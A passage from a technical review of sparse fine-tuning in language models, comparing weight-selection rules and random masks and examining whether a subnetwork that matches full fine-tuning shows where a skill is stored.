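| Taylor | (g × θ)² | 85.0 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 35.3 | 60.9 |
| FORCE | −g × θ, keeping the sign | 84.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 34.9 | 61.3 |
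| GRaSP | Weight's estimated effect on the overall gradient | 83.8 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 43.6 | 60.4 |
| SynFlow | Weight's share of the signal through the network, without data | 79.0 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 32.8 | 61.6 |
| Magnitude | Size of θ | 74.3 | 65.7 | 77.0 | 32.3 | 61.7 |
| LoRA, for comparison | – | 87.2 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 34.0 | 61.5 |

The gradient rule scores highest of the eight rules in every column, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this simple rule is the most reliable choice. On GLUE, its average over three runs beat the next-best rule's by 0.5 to 1.1 points, more than the variation between runs. The second-best rule is Fisher for BERT and RoBERTa, SNIP for OPT, GRaSP on GSM8K, and magnitude on MMLU, although magnitude comes last in the other four columns.

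The difference between SNIP and Taylor gives one measure of the noise in the table. The two rules should rank weights in the same order, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, and their GLUE scores are almost identical. But when Qwen2-7B was trained on one of the conversation sets, SNIP scored 70.5 on MMLU and Taylor 69.1, a gap of 1.4 points between rules that probably chose nearly the same weights. All eight rules are within 1.7 points of each other on MMLU, so those scores are little evidence of which rule is best.

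The scores in the GSM8K column vary much more, by 11 points, with the gradient rule and GRaSP well ahead of the rest. The model scored 21.1 before training, so training improved its score even with the weakest rule. The size of these masks is unclear because Liu and colleagues give the budget as 0.97% in one place and 0.18% in another.

Fisher's poor average for OPT-350m comes mostly from MNLI, a task with three possible answers, where it scored 35.5%, about the same as guessing. It averaged 86.9 on the other five tasks, compared with 89.4 for the gradient rule. The MNLI score suggests that training failed, possibly because the learning rate was wrong for that mask. Liu and colleagues list one learning rate for each group of GLUE tasks and use it for every rule, so their comparison shows which masks train well at a shared rate. None of these results includes a random mask, so they don't show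 how much the better rules gained over random selection.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gradient rule should rank all weights together or give each layer an equal quota. Equal quotas changed the GLUE average by +0.3, −0.3 and −2.4 points in three models. Choosing a new mask every 1,000 steps raised the average by 0.9 points for BERT but lowered it by about 2 points for the two OPT models, so a mask fixed before training was usually good enough.

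### Large gradients and small weights

SNIP multiplies the gradient by the size of the weight, and in every column of the table it did worse than the gradient alone. Choudhary, Sulaiman and colleagues (2025), in *GaLLoP*, tried the opposite and divided the gradient by the size of the weight:

sᵢ = |gᵢ| / (|θᵢ| + ε)

where ε prevents division by zero, as in Adam. This favours weights that have large gradients but started near zero. The reasoning is that large gradients mark weights useful for the new task, while small weights matter less for what the model already knows.

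One experiment compared the new rule with SAFT, which uses the gradient alone, on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. Each model trained on one of eight commonsense question sets and then answered questions from all eight. With the same budgets and learning rate for both rules, the new rule scored roughly 10% higher on average, both on the set used for training and on the other seven. The gap narrowed at the largest budget, where the two masks share more weights. In a separate test with 20 random seeds, the new rule also had the highest median and the least variation.

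Together with the SNIP results, this is reasonable evidence that small weights are a good choice for training. But Choudhary and colleagues were testing their own method, and the size of the advantage is hard to interpret. They chose the best checkpoint from each run by its score on the test questions, which inflates the results for both rules. Accuracy also depends heavily on format. Before training, Gemma 2B got only 3–4% of the questions right, far below chance for questions with two to four options, so it must usually have failed to answer in the required form. Part of the improvement therefore comes from learning a fixed phrase such as "the correct answer is".

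Rounding could also favour small weights. When Choudhary and colleagues trained only the largest weights of Gemma 2B, accuracy stayed at 3–4%, while training only the smallest raised it to about 50–70%. Their main experiments used a learning rate of 0.00002 and computed in bfloat16. If they also stored the weights in that format, rounding would erase a typical Adam step for any weight larger than about 0.005. A mask of the largest weights would then hardly train at all, even if those weights could have learned the task. Repeating the test with weights stored at higher precision would show whether rounding contributed to the gap.

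### How much better than Fisher?

Chen and colleagues also compared their own rule, DualSFT, with five versions of Fisher scoring. DualSFT computes each weight's gradient on training examples and on held-out examples, then ranks weights by the product of the two. A weight scores highly if a training step would also reduce the held-out loss. The held-out loss includes a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. A final correction lowers the scores of weights with very large gradients.

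The researchers trained 5% of the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on programming tasks. The original model solved 28.7% of the problems in the HumanEval programming test, and full fine-tuning raised this to 44.7%. The five Fisher masks scored 42.7–43.3%, achieving 87–91% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and DualSFT scored 44.5%, achieving 99%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so DualSFT solved about two more than the best Fisher mask, averaged over three runs.

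The difference was slightly larger on four tests of abilities that the training did not target. DualSFT averaged 49.8 and the Fisher masks 47.6–48.1, compared with 50.9 for the original model. This is expected from a rule that penalises departures from the original model, and it makes DualSFT a better choice for keeping those abilities. The result is weaker evidence that the rule finds better weights for programming. Replacing Fisher scores with the simpler version of the new rule raised the HumanEval score by only 0.6 points in the most closely matched comparison, which used the same starting checkpoint, scoring examples and learning rate.

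When supervised training updated 5% of the weights, the choice between reasonable rules made little difference to performance on the target task. Four other published selection methods scored 42.3–43.5% with the same share of weights. This comparison didn't include a random mask either, so a random 5% might also have done fairly well.

### Two opposite results for random masks

Studies of reinforcement learning disagree most sharply about whether the rule matters. Zhang and colleagues used fixed Fisher masks to select subnetworks of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on mathematics for 1,000 steps. They compared each mask with two random masks of the same size, using four training seeds for every mask. The model solved 22.7% of the test problems before training and 56.4% after full training. The last column of the table gives the random masks' share of the improvement, calculated from the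 average scores.

| Budget | Fisher mask | Random masks | Improvement recovered, Fisher | Improvement recovered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7 | 23.2 | 80.0% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 51.4 | 23.9 | 85.2% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 54.0 | 26.4 | 92.9% | 11% |
| 1% | 55.0 | 31.1 | 95.9% | 25% |
| 5% | 56.0 | 47.6 | 98.8% | 74% |

At small budgets, training with the Fisher masks gave most of the improvement from full training, while training with the random masks gave almost none. The two random masks scored within one point of each other at every budget, so an unlucky draw is unlikely to explain the gap. Distillation showed a similar pattern on a harder test with only 30 problems. Random masks of 0.5% and 1% ended slightly below the starting score of 16.3%, while Fisher masks of the same sizes recovered 89% and 99% of the improvement from full training.

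By contrast, Adewuyi and colleagues trained 20 random masks, each covering 1% of the weights, and nearly all matched full training on mathematics or on sorting names, although any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.005. They also trained five masks at each of several smaller budgets. The average score stayed close to full training down to 0.05% of the weights, then fell sharply at 0.01% and below. At the 1% budget, a random mask also did better than training weights only in the first layer or only in the last. They conclude that a pretrained model contains many subnetworks that can learn the task and that none is privileged.

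Random masks with a budget of 1% recovered a quarter of the improvement in one study and essentially all of it in the other.

### The learning rate as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0000005, for full training, Fisher masks and random masks. Adewuyi and colleagues used 0.000001 for full training but 0.0001 for the 1% masks, a hundred times higher. Under Adam, a weight in a random 1% mask could therefore move roughly 0.0005 over the whole run in Zhang's study and 0.01 in Adewuyi's, twenty times as far.

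A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the disagreement. With sign descent again standing in for Adam, each step lowers the loss by about

η × Σᵢ mᵢ|gᵢ|

A random mask with budget p contains about a fraction p of the total gradient size, so at the same learning rate, training is about p times as fast as full training. Dividing the learning rate by p restores the speed of full training. The table compares this predicted increase in learning rate with the increases Adewuyi and colleagues used, relative to their rate for full training.

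| Budget | Increase that would restore the speed | Increase used, 0.5-billion models | Increase used, 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

At budgets of 0.05% and above, where random masks also worked, the rates are within a factor of two of the prediction. At 0.01% and below, the rates are well below the prediction and performance is worse.

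Curvature may explain why the learning rate could not keep rising. With a rate of η/p, the cross terms between pairs of weights have the same average effect as in full training, but the single-weight terms, ½HᵢᵢΔᵢ², add up to 1/p times as much. That is 100 times as much at a 1% budget and 10,000 times at 0.01%. At some point the single-weight terms outweigh the gain from the gradient, and training becomes unstable. Consistent with this, Adewuyi and colleagues report that training collapsed more often with random masks than without them.

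The same calculation suggests that, in the first study, 1,000 steps with a random 1% mask were equivalent to only about 10 steps of full training, and 1,000 steps with a 5% mask to about 50. In the second study, 100 steps with a 1% mask at the higher learning rate were equivalent to about 100 steps of full training. Leaving the learning rate unchanged would slow training much less with Fisher masks, because high-Fisher weights are the ones that can receive large gradients. Training with random masks in the first study may therefore have been slow rather than ineffective.

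This calculation ignores gradient noise and doesn't predict a mask's final accuracy. It makes the two results compatible, but it doesn't show that random masks would have matched Fisher masks in the first study. A higher learning rate might also have improved the Fisher masks, although theirs probably can't be raised as far because the model is more sensitive to the weights they select.

### Other differences between the studies

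The two studies also drew their random masks differently. Adewuyi and colleagues took 1% of each weight matrix or vector, while Zhang and colleagues drew from the whole model at once. The difference should hardly matter at a 1% budget. A draw from the whole model takes 10,000 weights, give or take 100, from a matrix of one million. Even from a normalisation layer with 2,000 weights, it would take 20, give or take four or five.

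Training length could matter more. Adewuyi and colleagues trained for only 100 to 150 steps, and a full-training baseline is easier to match if it is still improving when training stops. They also used a batch size of 512, while Zhang and colleagues used 32 answers per step. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, which may make large updates safer. Neither difference explains why random masks did so badly in the longer run, unless the learning rate was also too low for them.

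The models and tasks differ too. Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained 34 points from full training, so a weak mask could fall far short of that. Adewuyi and colleagues show their scores only in charts, so it is hard to tell exactly how much full training improved their models and how much of that gain each mask recovered. If their models improved mainly by learning to present answers correctly, almost any subset of weights might be enough.

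Adewuyi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why random masks should work. They argue that reinforcement learning changes the model's outputs only a little at each step, so only a few directions in weight space matter, and a random mask can approximate movement in all of them. As evidence, they estimate that the gradients from a 150-step run span about 44 directions. But 150 gradients can't span more than 150 directions, however complicated the task, so the estimate was bound to be low.

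The argument also assumes that the important directions are spread fairly evenly over the weights, but measurements by Zhang and colleagues cast doubt on this. In their model, the 0.05% of weights with the highest Fisher information accounted for about 80% of the total, so by this measure they were on average about 1,600 times as sensitive as the average weight overall. The two studies used different models, so this does not refute the theory, but it does suggest that random masks may depend on a few very sensitive weights. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, a random 1% mask would contain about 8,500 of the top 0.05%.

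### A fair comparison

A decisive comparison would use one model, one dataset and one reinforcement-learning method, with the same batch size, numerical precision and number of steps for every mask. The researcher would tune the learning rate separately for full training, Fisher masks and random masks, with the same number of trials for each, because a shared rate favours whichever mask it happens to suit. They would choose each rate on separate validation problems and train until the scores stopped improving. The comparison would also need several random masks, some of them layer-matched.

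Another test would take less compute. It would leave Zhang and colleagues' calculation for full training as it is and retrain only the random 1% masks, at a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.0000005. If they reached about 55%, the gap between random and Fisher masks at that budget would have come almost entirely from the learning rate. If they stayed near 31% or collapsed, the choice of weights would matter much more than Adewuyi and colleagues suggest. Training random masks that exclude the top 0.05% of weights by Fisher information would then show whether successful random masks need a few sensitive weights.

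### What a better ranking shows

The Fisher result covers only one learning rate, but it shows that a score computed before training can pick out a subset of 0.1% of the weights that learns most of the task under ordinary settings, where random weights learn almost none of it. A researcher who wants to train few weights without a long search for the right learning rate has good reason to use a gradient or Fisher rule.

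But this advantage reflects how easily the weights learn. Weight D in the four-weight example could also learn the whole task, but it would have ranked far below B and C in a comparison at a single learning rate. A mask can rank first in such a comparison because its weights have large gradients, because they are small enough that rounding doesn't erase their updates, or because the chosen rate keeps them stable.

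Even a high score doesn't show how much the selected weights contributed in full fine-tuning, because changes to other weights may have produced most of the improvement.

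## Whether a matching subnetwork shows where a skill is stored

When a small mask matches full fine-tuning, it is tempting to conclude that the selected weights hold the skill. That conclusion rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The subset matches full fine-tuning.
2. Other subsets of the same size do not.
3. The fully fine-tuned model relies on the subset.
4. Other sound rules would select much the same subset.

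Therefore, the skill is stored in that subset.

Here, a selection rule is sound if its masks match full fine-tuning, beat their controls and matter to the finished model. Without this condition, anyone could refute the argument with a bad rule that selects the wrong weights.

| Premise | Test that bears on it | Rules that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The subset matches | Grafting or masked retraining | Learned masks for grafting, gradient and Fisher rules for retraining, movement rules for either |
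| Equal-sized subsets do not | The same test on random and layer-matched masks, and a new search that excludes the subset | None without separate controls |
| The model relies on the subset | Reverting the subset | Damage rules that revert weights; other rules need a separate test |
| Other sound rules agree | Overlap between masks, compared with chance | None alone |

### What each premise requires

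Grafting and masked retraining both test for a match, but only grafting uses values from the original run. Masked retraining shows that a subset can learn the skill. Weight D in the four-weight example could also learn it, even though D contributed almost nothing to the full run.

Retraining would be better evidence if the selected weights returned to the values they reached in the full run. Balashov reports that over 99.9% of all weights were identical after full and masked reinforcement learning, and concludes that the mask recovers the specific solution of the full run. But much of this agreement comes from how the mask is defined. In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME experiment, about 80% of the weights were outside the mask, so they had to agree within the tolerance of 0.00001. Overall, 90.5% of the weights agreed within that tolerance, which means that only about half of the selected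 weights did.

A random control shows how well a typical subset performs, but it can't show that no other subset would work. For RoBERTa-base, the number of possible masks of 8,500 weights has more than 37,000 digits. Even if a 1,000-digit number of them worked, random draws would almost certainly never find one. A stricter control would repeat the search with the first mask's weights excluded. Finding an equally good second mask would refute the premise that no other subset works, however badly random masks performed.

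Reverting a subset of weights tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on them. The main experiments by Panigrahi and colleagues graft and retrain the selected weights but do not revert them, so they do not test this. If reverting the weights does not remove the skill, the result is also hard to interpret, because another part of the model may perform the same function.

Little evidence exists on whether sound selection rules pick the same weights. The most informative case is SST-2, where the small Fisher and learned grafts both worked well but shared only 17% of their weights.

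Selection rules may agree more easily in models trained to be sparse. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trains a network on several tasks with a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero. It describes conditions under which removal scores and Taylor scores, which use gradients to estimate the damage from removal, recover the same set of coefficients. The proof assumes that the trained network behaves locally like a simpler model and that the important coefficients score clearly above the rest. It also uses a penalty that is infinitely steep at zero, while the penalty in the actual training has a finite slope there. Even if the theory applies, the penalty could have created the location that both scores find. The same concern applies to the movement penalty that made sparse grafts possible in RoBERTa models trained with AdamW.

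### The case for a location

A successful graft is good evidence that the selected updates contain something useful. The grafted model contains only pretrained weights and weights from the original fine-tuning run, so no later training could have produced a different solution.

The grafts also agreed with the fine-tuned model more often than their accuracies alone would predict. If the grafts' errors were unrelated to the model's, the two would agree on about 76% of the QNLI examples and 86% of the SST-2 examples, but they agreed on 89% and 95%. Some of the extra agreement must come from examples that are hard for most models, so a better baseline would be the agreement between two separate fine-tuning runs.

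The best evidence that skills are stored in separate locations comes from a 2023 experiment by Panigrahi and colleagues. They trained one RoBERTa-base model on eight tasks together, covering sentiment, inference between sentences, paraphrase and classification. The model performed about as well on each task as a model trained on that task alone. They then searched for a mask for each task, using only that task's loss.

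The masks overlapped little when the searches started from an empty mask, although those for similar tasks, such as the inference tasks SNLI and MNLI, overlapped slightly more. Each graft mainly helped its own task and a few similar ones. This transfer could be one-sided. The mask for MRPC, a paraphrase task, helped with the duplicate questions in QQP, but the QQP mask did not help with MRPC.

Panigrahi and colleagues then formed five groups of tasks. For each group, they grafted every weight selected for any of its tasks. These combined grafts kept about 70% of the improvement on the group's tasks and related ones, but not on other tasks. Refining the grafts with ten gradient steps raised the figure to about 80%.

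This pattern supports the view that the subnetworks show where skills are stored, because the search did not select for it. A task's loss does not depend on how its mask affects other tasks or combines with other masks. The pattern also appeared in a multi-task model trained with AdamW, without the movement penalty that single-task models needed. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that learning several tasks together makes a model more likely to keep them separate.

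The low overlap between the tasks' subnetworks is less persuasive than the specific effects, because an unstable search could also produce it by selecting mostly different weights each time it ran on the same task. Repeating each task's search on the same model from different starting points would show how much of the low overlap comes from differences between the tasks.

The specific effects may also have a simpler explanation. The model answered each task by filling in a word in a prompt, and similar tasks often use the same answer words. A graft that mainly made those words more likely would help the tasks that use them and few others. The combined grafts are also difficult to interpret, because some of the missing 30% may already have been missing from the single-task grafts, while the rest would come from interference between them.

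Panigrahi and colleagues also used masks to reduce forgetting. RoBERTa scored 88.0 on QNLI when trained only on that task, but 67.5 after further training on AG News and SST-2. When each new task could change only the weights in its own mask, excluding any in earlier masks, the QNLI score was 86.5. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the masks found where the skills were stored. Later tasks couldn't change the weights in the QNLI mask, and the procedure restored all other weights to their pretrained values before testing QNLI. Later training therefore couldn't have affected the score, whichever weights the mask contained.

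Masks for different tasks can overlap. Mahdavinia and colleagues compared masks for mathematics, code and precise instructions, ranking updates by movement and curvature with a 40% budget. In the first layer's query and key matrices, all three masks selected nearly the same small set of input features. Across all the model's query and key matrices, the mathematics mask often selected twice as many weights as the instruction mask. The three updates came from separate fine-tuning runs, so the shared features probably reflect the pretrained model or the selection rule, and they can't be used to distinguish where each skill is stored.

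### Working subsets that are not natural units

A search can assemble a subset of weights that works but has no special role in the fine-tuned model. Suppose fine-tuning raises an output from 0 to 1 by changing 200 weights. Of these changes, 150 each add 0.02 to the output and 50 each subtract 0.04, for a total of 3 − 2 = 1. If we split the 150 helpful weights arbitrarily into three groups of 50, the changes in any one group are enough to raise the output to 1.

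| 50 selected weights | Output after grafting them | Output after reverting them |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three helpful groups | 1 | 0 |
| The opposing weights | −2 | 3 |
| Random selection, on average | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each helpful group matches the full update, beats a random control and is necessary to the fine-tuned model. The same is true of any other set of 50 helpful weights, and there are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ such sets. The weights were divided into groups arbitrarily, so none of the groups is a natural unit.

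A single search would give no sign that so many alternatives existed, so the problem is visible only when masks are compared. Two searches that started differently would typically select groups that share about a third of their weights. Gradient descent would not create opposing updates in a problem this simple, but real updates may well oppose one another, which may be why the larger Fisher graft did worse on AG News.

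A learned mask can also contain information about the task. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to select takes about 125,000 bits. The labels of the 8,192 QNLI training examples take 8,192 bits, so in principle the choice of weights could encode all of them. The search took only 100 steps and its grafts worked on new examples, so it probably didn't simply memorise the labels, but it may have learned part of the task.

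Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, give an example where selection alone has a large effect. They trained a small network to detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups were on. The mask kept the largest quarter of the trained first-layer weights and set the rest to zero. In one run, the mask lowered the trained network's accuracy from 97.8% to 72.5%. Applying the same mask to the network's untrained starting weights gave 85.6%. The mask was based on trained weights, so it could carry over some of what the network had learned.

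Yavuz also tested groups of selected neurons on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced the outputs of all 12 with those from the first step alone. Across three models with roughly 1 to 2 billion weights, this made the model favor the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the outputs of 12 random neurons never did.

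Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. For some questions, one neuron was enough. A selected group can therefore be much larger than the effect requires. Separate working subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The tests changed neuron outputs rather than fine-tuning updates, and for each pair of subsets they measured the scores of the two answers, not what the model wrote.

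### Exact counts in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerated the alternatives in networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections with a path from input to output, with the rest of the network removed. Each connection has one weight, so this is much like testing a mask by zeroing the weights outside it.

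They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as about 536 different combinations of logic gates consistent with the circuit's behaviour. Knowing which connections were sufficient was therefore not enough to determine how they produced the answer.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of possible explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, counting each interpretation of each circuit separately. No network had exactly one explanation. These counts are lower limits, because this part of the study considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the count fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. This fall is consistent with the suggestion that multi-task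 training encourages localisation, but the training did not make the explanation unique.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers, which were small enough to search separately, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the complete network has at least 3,209.

The number of circuits probably overstates the number of distinct locations, because adding an unnecessary connection to a working circuit can produce another working circuit that is counted separately. But Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the simplest or sparsest. The greater limitation is scale, since the XOR network had only 18 connections. It also did not learn by fine-tuning a pretrained model.

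### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used words from four frequency bands, plus a control that sampled words by how often they occur. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in total. Each circuit was the set of connections between attention heads and multilayer perceptrons that remained after the researchers removed those that barely affected the output.

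These circuits met close equivalents of the first three premises. Each kept at least 73% of the full model's accuracy and outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and removing its connections reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. But the Jaccard overlap between circuits in the same model ranged from about 0.37 to 0.79. On average, circuits extracted from the same frequency band overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 more than circuits from different bands.

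The structural differences had little effect on function. Connections selected for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on that condition. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Those shared by all five recovered only 14–71%. The circuits therefore had a substantial common core, but the connections shared by all five left out some that the models needed in some form. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but transferred well.

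To check whether the tests could have missed separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall it from memory after another. In six models, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while removing multilayer perceptrons did the reverse. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits from different rules. The components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests could therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in a setting built to contain them.

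Transfer between frequency bands was incomplete in the main experiment. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two lower frequency bands scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from the two higher bands scored 72% on rarer words. The low-frequency circuits were larger, which may explain the difference.

The unit of selection also affects how complete a circuit appears. Keeping every outgoing connection from each selected component raised the accuracy of the strict common core by 22 to 85 percentage points. A mask over large units can hide its dependence on connections that the rule did not select, so rows or whole layers may look like more stable locations than individual weights.

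Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three explanations: noise in the extraction method, several minimal circuits, and redundancy in the model. Their results support the first two. Redundancy is also compatible with the evidence, but testing it would require removing several circuits from the same model, separately and together.

### Better masks that overlap less

If a reference mask showed where a skill is stored, better masks should usually overlap more with it. Bebchuk and Shavit tested this in their small networks, using the largest weights after training as the reference. They chose masks either by the size of the starting weights or by finding neurons whose responses were already close to useful patterns, then retrained from the starting weights. In many settings, though not all, the second method gave better accuracy or recovered more of the expected patterns, even though its masks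 overlapped less with the reference mask.

Retraining often moved a pattern to a different neuron. If we compared individual neurons, we would count this as a failure even though the network still had the pattern. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore call the mask a "witness" to an underlying set of patterns, since other masks can lead to the same patterns.

The reference mask also lost some of its advantage when the network started from new random weights, so its usefulness depended on the values of the weights it selected as well as their positions. Fine-tuning starts from structured pretrained weights, so its masks may be more stable. Still, this result is a reason not to treat overlap with one successful mask as a measure of correctness.

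### Three readings of a successful mask

A successful mask might identify a unique location, find one member of a family of sufficient sets, or mainly reflect the rule that produced it. Each reading predicts different results:

| Reading | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Unique location | Sound rules and repeated searches select mostly the same weights, well above layer-matched chance. Reverting them removes the skill, and a search that excludes them finds no comparable mask. |
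| One member of a family | Searches on the same update find masks with little overlap that perform equally well. Excluding the first mask does not prevent another search from succeeding. |
| Product of the rule | The mask changes greatly with the rule or its settings but little with the task, or the search produces the skill from an update that never contained it. |

Both readings can be partly true. If many subsets work, the selection rule determines which one the researcher finds. The resulting mask can still contain useful updates, even though exactly which updates it includes depends partly on the search. Eswar and colleagues' refusal masks may be an example. They differed more between rules than between related topics, yet the masks found by relevance propagation beat layer-matched controls.

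A more serious possibility is that the search itself supplies the skill. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune the model on shuffled labels, then use the correct labels to search the resulting update for a mask. If this graft performed as well as one from ordinary fine-tuning, the ordinary graft's success would be little evidence of what ordinary fine-tuning had stored. If it failed, ordinary fine-tuning must have contributed something that the search could not supply. Movement masks largely avoid this problem because their selection rule uses no labels after fine-tuning.

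The answer may also depend on whether we look at layers, neurons or individual weights. A skill might always use the same layers but different weights within them, or the same internal pattern in different neurons. In the first case, finding the same layers each time would support the claim that the skill is stored in those layers, but not that it is stored in a particular set of 8,500 weights.

### Whether redundancy is a form of storage

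One reply is that a skill can be stored in one subset even if other subsets can also produce it. A file copied to two disks is stored on both, and a model may likewise store a skill redundantly.

This is a good reply if the copies exist in the same fine-tuned model. Two non-overlapping grafts from one update could provide evidence that they do. The random masks that Adewuyi and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning don't provide it, because each successful mask belonged to a separately trained model. They show that the model could learn the task in many places, but not that full fine-tuning put copies of the skill in all of them.

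Two successful grafts from the same update may not be copies of each other. In the example with 200 weights, any helpful group could produce the full output alone, yet reverting just one group removed the whole improvement. If two groups were copies, removing the skill would require reverting both. Testing for redundancy therefore requires grafting each subset separately, reverting each separately, and reverting both together.

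Whether uniqueness matters depends on the researcher's purpose. One working graft is enough to transfer a skill to another copy of the pretrained model, but removing the skill also requires dealing with any other subsets that can produce it. Méloux and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation may be useful for prediction or control without being unique. If uniqueness does matter, they suggest stricter criteria, including a causal justification for the parts left out. For a mask over updates, that means testing what the updates outside the mask can do.

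Even a unique subset would contain only what fine-tuning added. The selected updates still depend on the pretrained weights around them. When Panigrahi and colleagues set those other weights to zero without retraining, the masks they tested failed.
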